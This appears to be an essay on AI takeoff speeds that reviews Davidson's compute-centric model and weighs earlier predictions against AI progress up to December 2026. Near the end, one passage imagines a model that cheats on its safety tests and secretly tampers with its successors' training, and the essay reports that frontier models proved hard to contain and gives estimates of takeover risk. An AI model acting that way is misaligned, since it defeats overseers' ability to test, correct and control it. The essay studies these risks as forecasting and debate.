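In January 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He estimated the length of a takeoff, measured from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do all of them. His central estimate was about three years, with no sudden jump.

A cognitive task is any work that a person could do remotely or that the brain does during a physical job, such as a plumber working out what is wrong with a pipe. Davidson weighted each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if using it would be profitable, organisations could rearrange their work to use it within a year, and there is enough computing power to run enough copies to replace the people doing the task.

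World output was about $100 trillion a year and workers received about half of it, so AI at the 20% mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson thought 5% would be too low a starting point, since a single success such as driverless cars might reach it. By 50%, AI might already be transforming the world.

### Effective compute and the gap

Davidson ranked AI systems by the effective compute needed to train them. This is the amount of computation, adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. If the algorithms of 2025 need only a tenth as much computation as those of 2020 for the same result, each operation in 2025 counts as ten. For the largest training run in the world:

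effective compute = money spent × operations per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

The model assumes that some amount of computation, perhaps enormous, would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020. Davidson's median guess was 10³⁶ operations, adapted from an earlier report in which Cotra compared AI with biological systems such as the brain. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴. He guessed that AI at the 20% mark would need 10³², 10,000 times less than AGI, but he thought the ratio could be anywhere from ten to 100 million.

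The evidence for the size of the gap was weak. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as training its predecessor, GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. A comparison with human brains suggests a smaller factor, about 100. Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points. If that relationship continued, a brain ten times as large would bring about 120 extra points, which seemed enough to cross the gap, and a model ten times as large needs about 100 times as much computation to train.

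How long it takes to cross the gap depends on how fast effective compute grows. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives an example in which spending grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, and chips and algorithms each improve at 40%. The rates add to 110%, so effective compute triples every year. A millionfold gap takes about 13 years to cross at that rate, and the 10,000-fold gap would take a little over eight.

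Davidson's first estimate with his own growth rates was also about eight years. He assumed that investors "wake up" to the value of AI and spend much more on it, but that nobody uses the resulting systems except for demonstrations.

### How AI speeds up its own development

The full model adds the effects of AI taking over tasks, which speeds up research on algorithms and chips and raises world output, leaving more money for training. These effects grow as AI improves. The model expresses this feedback loop, which Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued about, as a set of equations.

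If AI does a share *x* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which raises output by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). The gain can be larger because AI may do far more of its tasks than people did, but the tasks left to people limit it. Davidson's best guess for this bottleneck gives a maximum of 1/(1 − *x*)³.

| Share of tasks AI does | Smallest increase in output | Largest increase in output |
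|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The same equations apply to research, where "output" means the amount of research done in a year. The full model also limits the gains when machinery or computing power for experiments runs short.

A simpler calculation shows how much the feedback shortens takeoff. If each extra percentage point of tasks takes the same amount of research to automate, and AI provides only the smallest increase in the table, the time each point takes is proportional to the share of tasks people still do. That share falls from 80% to zero during takeoff and averages 40%, so takeoff lasts 40% as long as it would without AI's help. Davidson's detailed simulations gave almost the same ratio.

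| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple version | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| Best guesses, including help from AI | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 years |

The research group Epoch AI programmed the model and ran the simulations, which it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Each simulation drew its inputs at random from Davidson's ranges. The median takeoff was shorter than five years partly because Davidson discarded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks, which removed many of the largest gaps. Some simulations also made AI research easier to automate than other work.

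### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson then adjusted the results by judgment. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump that the model could not represent. He also lengthened takeoffs in general by about 30%, because companies need time to gather data, put AI to use and move staff to new work. His final probabilities are conditional on AGI arriving by 2100.

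| Takeoff takes less than | Starting at 20% of tasks in the economy | Starting at 20% of tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | No figure given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The last column measures the time until AI can do all of AI research. Takeoff looks slower there because Davidson expected AI to automate its own field first. He expected this because AI has plenty of code to learn from, the work needs little physical labour, and AI researchers understand their own jobs and face few regulations. By the time AI could do 20% of tasks in the economy, it might already do 40% of those in AI research and make progress there 1.8 times as fast. Measuring from 20% of AI research therefore includes earlier, slower years that measuring from 20% of the whole economy leaves out.

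Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI unless people deliberately slowed down. In an example that Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten, 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI algorithms every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. The example assumes that ideas get harder to find, so that the next doubling, once AGI exists, takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. A tenth of the computing power used to train the AGI could run 100 million copies of it. Dividing the work among those copies gives a doubling in about two weeks, but Davidson allowed about a month.

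Research of this kind might keep accelerating even with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson put the chance of that at about 65%, down from an initial 85%. The acceleration might not continue if progress depends on experiments that need more computing power, or on algorithms that work well only on larger machines.

### Continuous, fast and still "slow"

Davidson thought Christiano's 2018 essay made a good case that takeoff would be continuous. He put the chance of a jump of more than ten years' progress around the human level at only about 6%. But even assuming no jump, he gave a 15% chance that takeoff would last under a year and a 60% chance that it would last under five. Alexander compared such a fast but continuous takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, where each point on the slope is only slightly lower than the last but the descent is still terrifying.

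Gloor had similarly argued in 2019 that a steep enough curve could be dangerous even without a break in it. Davidson showed how ordinary-looking assumptions about investment and research could produce such a curve. This greatly weakens the argument that continuous progress would give a long warning, though the number of years depends on guesses about the gap.

The model also supports Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff brings AI's effects forward. If the amount of effective compute needed for AGI stays the same, a larger gap means that useful AI arrives and starts helping with research sooner. When Davidson narrowed the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years, full automation was delayed by about three years.

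The model's Monte Carlo analysis gives a 74% probability that takeoff is slow by Christiano's doubling test. Even so, growth goes from ordinary to explosive quickly. Five years before AI could do all cognitive tasks, the median doubling time was 8.4 years, or growth of about 9% a year. One year before, it was 0.7 years.

The 74% is probably too high, because the model assumes that people use AI as soon as it is available. Davidson thought adoption delays would be longer for weak systems than for strong ones, which would make output rise more abruptly. He expected the gap between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year and AI being able to kill everyone to be many years shorter than in the model. The dangerous AI might even come first. He also gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year, which is close to Kokotajlo's objection to using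 output as a warning.

If people kept control of AI, however, Davidson expected its effects to grow more slowly than its abilities. AI might take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, because workers would resist and people would hesitate to let machines make every decision.

### Criticisms and replies

When Alexander reviewed the report in June 2023, he suspected that forecasters adjust their assumptions, perhaps unconsciously, until the results match prevailing opinion. The model's median date for full automation, 2043, fitted that opinion well. He was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff, since there was no common view for it to match and it sounded "kind of crazy". He also tried the model online and found that changing the inputs easily moved the date of AGI but seldom removed the explosive growth. To remove it, he had to assume that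 extra researchers barely help or that bottlenecks stop nearly all progress, and neither assumption seemed to match real economies.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that Davidson misused his evidence about the gap. Some language tests seemed to need 10,000 times as much computation as others, and jobs vary more than language tests do, so the true gap should be at least that large. Evidence from brains also gives only a minimum, because people are good and bad at roughly the same things as one another, while AI can be superb at one task and useless at the next. The review argues that Davidson should have used the largest of these minimums, which would make takeoff slower, instead of averaging it with the smaller ones.

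Davidson acknowledged that the brain comparisons ignore AI's uneven strengths. But he thought a gap much larger than 100,000-fold would be hard to reconcile with how intelligence varies with brain size in people and chimpanzees. He also argued that it is hard to automate only part of a job, because the tasks are interconnected and businesses usually need decades to separate them. If takeoff lasts only a few years, AI may have to be nearly good enough to do a whole job before anyone can easily use it to do a fifth of one.

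The reviewer also doubted that runaway growth was possible unless the delay between inventing something and using it shrank almost to zero. Davidson did not expect long delays in AI research or chip production, because neither depends on winning over the public. His definition of tasks that AI can readily do also allowed for up to a year of adjustment. His answer is reasonable for research, but the model's figures for world output are still too optimistic.

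Another critic found that the model's equations link early and late tasks in a way Davidson had not defended. With a gap of 10,000 times, AI that does 5% of tasks needs about 27 times less effective compute than AI that does 20%. If AGI turns out to be 1,000 times harder and the 20% mark stays where it was, the equations make the 5% mark about 12 times easier to reach. Investors then wake up about two and a half years earlier, even though only the difficulty of the last tasks has changed. The critic thought one could learn little about the real world from the results without an argument that its parts fit together as the equations assume.

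Past progress in games also seems to conflict with the forecast. AI took decades to pass through the range of human ability in chess, Go and draughts, but Davidson expected it to do so across most paid work in under ten years. He suggested that the games took longer because they had received less investment and AI had not been helping to improve itself, and because paid players differ much less in ability than beginners and champions do. He considered the question very important and unsettled.

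The model does not address the possibility Yudkowsky cared about most, that a new kind of AI could make the old trends irrelevant. Davidson tried to strengthen the argument from evolution so that it would withstand Christiano's reply. He imagined evolution selecting for speed, producing cheetahs and falcons, and then by accident producing humans, who are slow but invent cars and rockets. In this example, evolution selects for speed all along, yet a new kind of mind still causes a sudden jump in speed. Davidson thought such a history would be two or three times as likely in a world where a new technique could suddenly transform AI, but it changed his view only slightly because it was a single imagined example. Alexander concluded that the model describes how existing methods will develop and that people who expect a new method will not like it. Its results are therefore not evidence against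 Yudkowsky's view, or against the brain-like AI that Byrnes later described.

### Later revisions

Davidson called his probabilities "still massively in flux", and his published figures have changed. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median date of 2045 for AGI, compared with 2.9 years and 2043 in the main results. By mid-2023, Alexander thought the model's date for investors recognizing AI's potential, around 2034, was far too late. By then, Cotra had moved her median for human-level AI to 2040, partly because of Davidson's work.

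The most important input to vary is the amount of computation AGI requires. Davidson noted that his median of 10³⁶ operations was higher than some other estimates, and he ran the model again with a median of about 10³¹. The median date for full automation moved to 2034, and the median takeoff shrank to 1.7 years. Takeoff shortens because the gap cannot be larger than the whole distance to AGI, and companies can cross a small gap quickly by putting more of the world's existing chips into one training run. So if AGI is easier to build than Davidson assumed, it will probably arrive sooner, with less time between the first large economic effects and full automation.

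## How the 2018 prediction compares with events up to December 2026

By December 2026, nearly nine years after Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*, companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. The world economy was still growing at close to the 3% a year of recent decades.

### World output

Christiano's test is undecided because neither the four-year doubling of output nor the one-year doubling has happened. At 3% a year, output grows by less than 13% in four years. Forecasters do not expect a sudden change soon, at least in the United States. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports a poll in which macroeconomists predicted continued American growth and most often put the start of the next recession in 2029 or later.

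The test is harder to pass the sooner explosive growth arrives, because years of 3% growth add almost nothing to the four-year doubling that must come first. The table below assumes 3% annual growth up to 2026, then steady growth until the first one-year doubling.

| Start of the first one-year doubling | Annual growth needed from 2027 until then for a slow takeoff |
|---|---|
| January 2028 | 83% |
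| January 2029 | 37% |
| January 2030 | 25% |
| January 2031 | 19% |

Growth of 83% in 2027 would be close to a one-year doubling. Anyone who expects AI to double world output every year from 2028 should therefore expect a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, even if AI improves smoothly. If the doublings start in 2040 instead, growth could still rise gradually for 13 years first.

Powerful AI could also arrive soon without affecting output much for years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accepted that AI capabilities were already exploding, but thought growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They suggested 4–5% as a more reasonable expectation. At that rate, output would take 14 to 18 years to double. They contrasted this with AI industry predictions, which ranged from 10–15% a year to annual doublings. They also noted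 that Anthropic's own economic model reached double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

If they are right, superintelligence could arrive long before either doubling happens. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objects to the test more generally. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, he calls it arbitrary and sees no reason to think about worlds that pass it separately from worlds that fail.

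### Investment and revenue

In 2021 Christiano expected the value of AI companies to soar and their research spending to reach the trillions before any AI could end the world. Yudkowsky nearly ruled out spending on that scale. The world was then spending roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and development. So far, events favour Christiano. Anthropic alone had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), which cites a securities filing. Econbrowser reported that the largest cloud companies planned to increase their capital spending by $500 billion over 2026 levels. Capital spending differs from research spending, but companies now need data centres for both research and sales.

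Stock markets also look much as he described. Technology companies make up between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, depending on which ones count as technology. The surveyed economists thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next recession.

These sums are large for one industry, but an extra $500 billion of investment equals only about half a percent of world output. Most of that investment is a bet on what AI will do later, so revenue is a better guide to the work AI already does for customers. Fortune put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). At that rate,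 the two companies' annual sales would equal roughly a thousandth of world output.

Their combined revenue therefore grew more than fivefold in a year. In Christiano's simple model of an economy with human output and AI output, a takeoff is slow only if AI output grows no faster than about threefold a year. Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI output, because customers may gain much more than they pay and because young companies often grow quickly for a while. Anthropic's quarterly growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but 47% a quarter would still compound to about 4.7-fold a year. If AI's contribution to the economy kept growing that fast, the takeoff would be too fast to count as slow in Christiano's model, even if growth were continuous.

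The scale of the business therefore supports Christiano's view. The speed of its growth fits his forecasts less well, because he had expected revenue from OpenAI's programming assistant to double each year. Yudkowsky had named programming assistants as a business where revenue might jump, and programmers are among the most important customers for Claude.

### Capability trends

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score within days, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195*.

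Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts required ten years of progress for a moderate discontinuity, which would be 140 points here. Five points is far below that threshold, although few advances could meet it when the trend is this fast. A rival soon reached the same score, which also fits Christiano's expectation that the leader's competitors would have AI nearly as good.

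Progress inside Anthropic has clearly sped up. METR found, from an internal version of the same index, that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

It is unclear whether the line became steeper or jumped. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's published graph in several ways and suspected a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger type of model, followed by a moderate acceleration as its researchers began using it. A line with both features matched the points quite well if the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had argued against a jump alone, and the graph has too few points to rule out a combination of the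 two. In either case, Anthropic moved ahead of its trend by months, rather than going from a nearly useless system to an overwhelmingly powerful one.

METR also estimates the length of the tasks AI can finish, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated how quickly that length was doubling for tasks that AI completes half the time.

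| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Longer historical trend | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |

Greenblatt had thought that greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts, might cause a jump to eight-hour tasks by then. The expansion happened, but he saw no very large jumps. This is good evidence that progress was continuous in programming, the skill AI developers were trying hardest to improve.

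Tasks at work are messier than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The tasks forecast in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as those at either company. Naam also found that the gap was widening, because the task length observed at OpenAI had grown much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

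This weakens the case for expecting superintelligence almost at once, and it helps explain how benchmark scores could rise so fast while output stayed on trend. It does not suggest a jump, because the real tasks were getting longer too.

Forecasters who tried to extend the trends have mostly been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and only the heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Todd's own "continuation of trend" figures up to the end of 2026 were also too low.

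*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff from fully automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. However, Mowshowitz judged that AI research had doubled in speed several months earlier than in the scenario.

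Events up to 2026 loosely fit Barnett's definition of a continuous takeoff. People who extrapolated from the trends correctly predicted the direction of progress but misjudged its speed. Still, nobody has shown that AI went suddenly from nearly useless to generally competent.

### Proofs and withheld models

In November 2026 Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*. The proof counts strongly against Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain research aids like Google.

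Scott Alexander illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. The actual proof came after years of increasingly capable systems, including those that won silver and then gold medals at the Olympiad. That path to the proof favours Christiano.

The state of the economy at the time favours Yudkowsky's view, and Christiano had conceded in 2021 that impressive AI with little economic value would count against his own. Pure mathematics is a weak test of this, because even a difficult proof earns almost nothing. The broader comparison counts more against Christiano, because he predicted both alarm and rapid growth, and only the alarm has occurred.

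The AI on sale to customers may also be well behind the best AI that exists. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Axios also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

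Christiano's argument about profits depends on companies deploying each system before they have a much better one. Revenue figures show that they still do this with their public models. But if they keep their best systems inside the laboratory, people outside could see ordinary economic growth and modest products until quite late, even if progress inside was gradual. This resembles one of the ways Kokotajlo described in which people could lose control of AI before economic growth accelerates. It therefore supports critics who doubt that economic output would give early warning, though not the idea of a sudden jump in AI itself.

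### How participants judge the record

In a 2025 discussion on Buck Shlegeris's LessWrong page, one participant who had reread part of the 2021 debate thought Christiano looked slightly better than Yudkowsky. Christiano had predicted more investment, more revenue and smoother progress in programming before AGI, but he had been wrong about Nvidia and had lost the Olympiad bet. The participant found the two hard to compare because Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions.

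A former MIRI worker recalled understanding Yudkowsky to mean that AI would go from being capable of almost no intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. On that reading, events have already refuted him, because AI has been doing useful intellectual work for years. Another participant in the discussion thought it was too early to conclude this. They said that the best available language model could barely reason until December 2024, that two systems had won Olympiad gold eight months later, and that a model beyond human comprehension might be only a couple of years away. This understates what AI could do before December 2024, because specialised systems had reached silver-medal standard that July. But the participant is right that Yudkowsky's most important prediction concerned AI more advanced than anything available in 2025.

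Another participant replied that takeoff had not started. World output had not doubled in a four-year period or a one-year period, and AI had no discernible effect on it, so people had not yet had much chance to learn whether takeoff would be slow. An opponent answered that takeoff had begun in an unexpected form. Researchers had once measured takeoff from AGI to superintelligence, but they had got programs that were better than most people at some things and worse at others, and these programs were already speeding up programming and mathematics. The first participant then argued that if takeoff had begun, it was fast in Christiano's sense, because the world was plainly not yet transformed.

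That last argument is strong for anyone who also expects superintelligence within a few years, but weaker for someone who expects AI to take a decade or more to spread through the economy. The participant did not expect short timelines, so the argument was conditional on them.

In a separate thread, a defender of fast takeoff admitted that progress had been mildly smoother than expected. In their view, the break was always supposed to come when AI became good enough at AI research to improve itself. They offered to bet at two-to-one odds that Christiano's central predictions would fail, because AI was advancing much faster than it was creating economic value. The other side did not see why going from 99.99% to 100% automation of research should suddenly change everything. The bet and this objection are compatible, since growth could fail the doubling test without a sudden change at full automation.

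A 2026 reassessment of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* was harsher on him. Its writer argued that his list of dangers relied on a sharp gain in capabilities that had not occurred, even though developers were already using AI heavily in their research. The writer added that people around Yudkowsky had predicted AI's path quite precisely. A commenter objected that this was true of hardly anyone except Christiano, who had also made mistakes. Another commenter answered that several people had agreed with Christiano's predictions at the time, and that they themselves would have predicted badly if they had deferred to MIRI.

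Others doubted that smooth progress up to 2026 was reassuring. One of them imagined a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last. The first few seem harmless, the next seems probably all right, and the one after that cheats on its safety tests and secretly tampers with the training of its successors. In this scenario, danger rises abruptly even though capability rises gradually. Yudkowsky had made the same point about AIs that wait until they can hide everything, and evidence from the earlier models alone cannot refute it.

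### Christiano's view in 2026

The commenter who objected to the praise for Yudkowsky's opponents had spoken to Christiano a few days before and reported that he now thought a slow takeoff, by his own definition, was only 40% likely. This is second-hand, and the commenter gave no reasons, but it continues the fall in Christiano's published estimates, from 70% in 2018 to 50–60% by the time of his reply about AI output that triples every year.

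One possible explanation comes from a 2022 exchange with Christiano, who guessed there was about a 15% chance of a "singularity" by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Somebody told him that putting the 2030 figure at 50% would also mean expecting a faster takeoff, more concentrated in a few places, and a less competent response from governments.

His timelines have since become much shorter. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quoted him as saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He described the previous three to six months as extremely alarming.

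Christiano was more specific about dates in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview published the following week. Speaking as a private citizen, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" that superintelligence would arrive within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them much.

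These figures are consistent with the reported 40%. Suppose he gives a one-third chance to superintelligence arriving by late 2027, with output doubling within a year soon afterwards. A slow takeoff would be almost impossible in that case. To reach 40% overall, he would need to think it about 60% likely otherwise, which is close to his earlier estimates. He may not reason this way, and output might lag behind superintelligence, but a change of mind about dates could account for most of the fall, even if he thinks a sudden jump in AI is no more likely than before.

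Christiano also said there was "very little chance" of making the transition in a way that looked smooth. In context, he was talking about how badly people were prepared and how much they would need to slow down, not the shape of the capability curve. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture was remarkably close to one he might have given a decade earlier.

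*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the board member attributed his change of view to METR's finding and to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. His main short-term worry was that AI was increasingly automating AI development, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of research. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reported the same expectation from the lectures.

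Automated research is now the reason people usually give for expecting a sharp break from the trend. Ajeya Cotra, who had defended Christiano's position in 2021, estimated how much AI is already speeding up this research in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Overall progress depends on both computing power and better algorithms, so doubling its pace through algorithms alone requires them to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimated that labour must speed up about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelve times. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence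 within a year.

Davidson was more cautious. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he said the evidence had strongly shortened his timelines but made him only moderately more confident in an intelligence explosion. AI had already doubled the pace without running short of computing power for experiments. This ruled out the strongest claims, that such shortages would prevent any acceleration, but shortages could still take effect later.

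Forecasts of what follows still differ widely. In late November, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil thought it about 20% likely. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.
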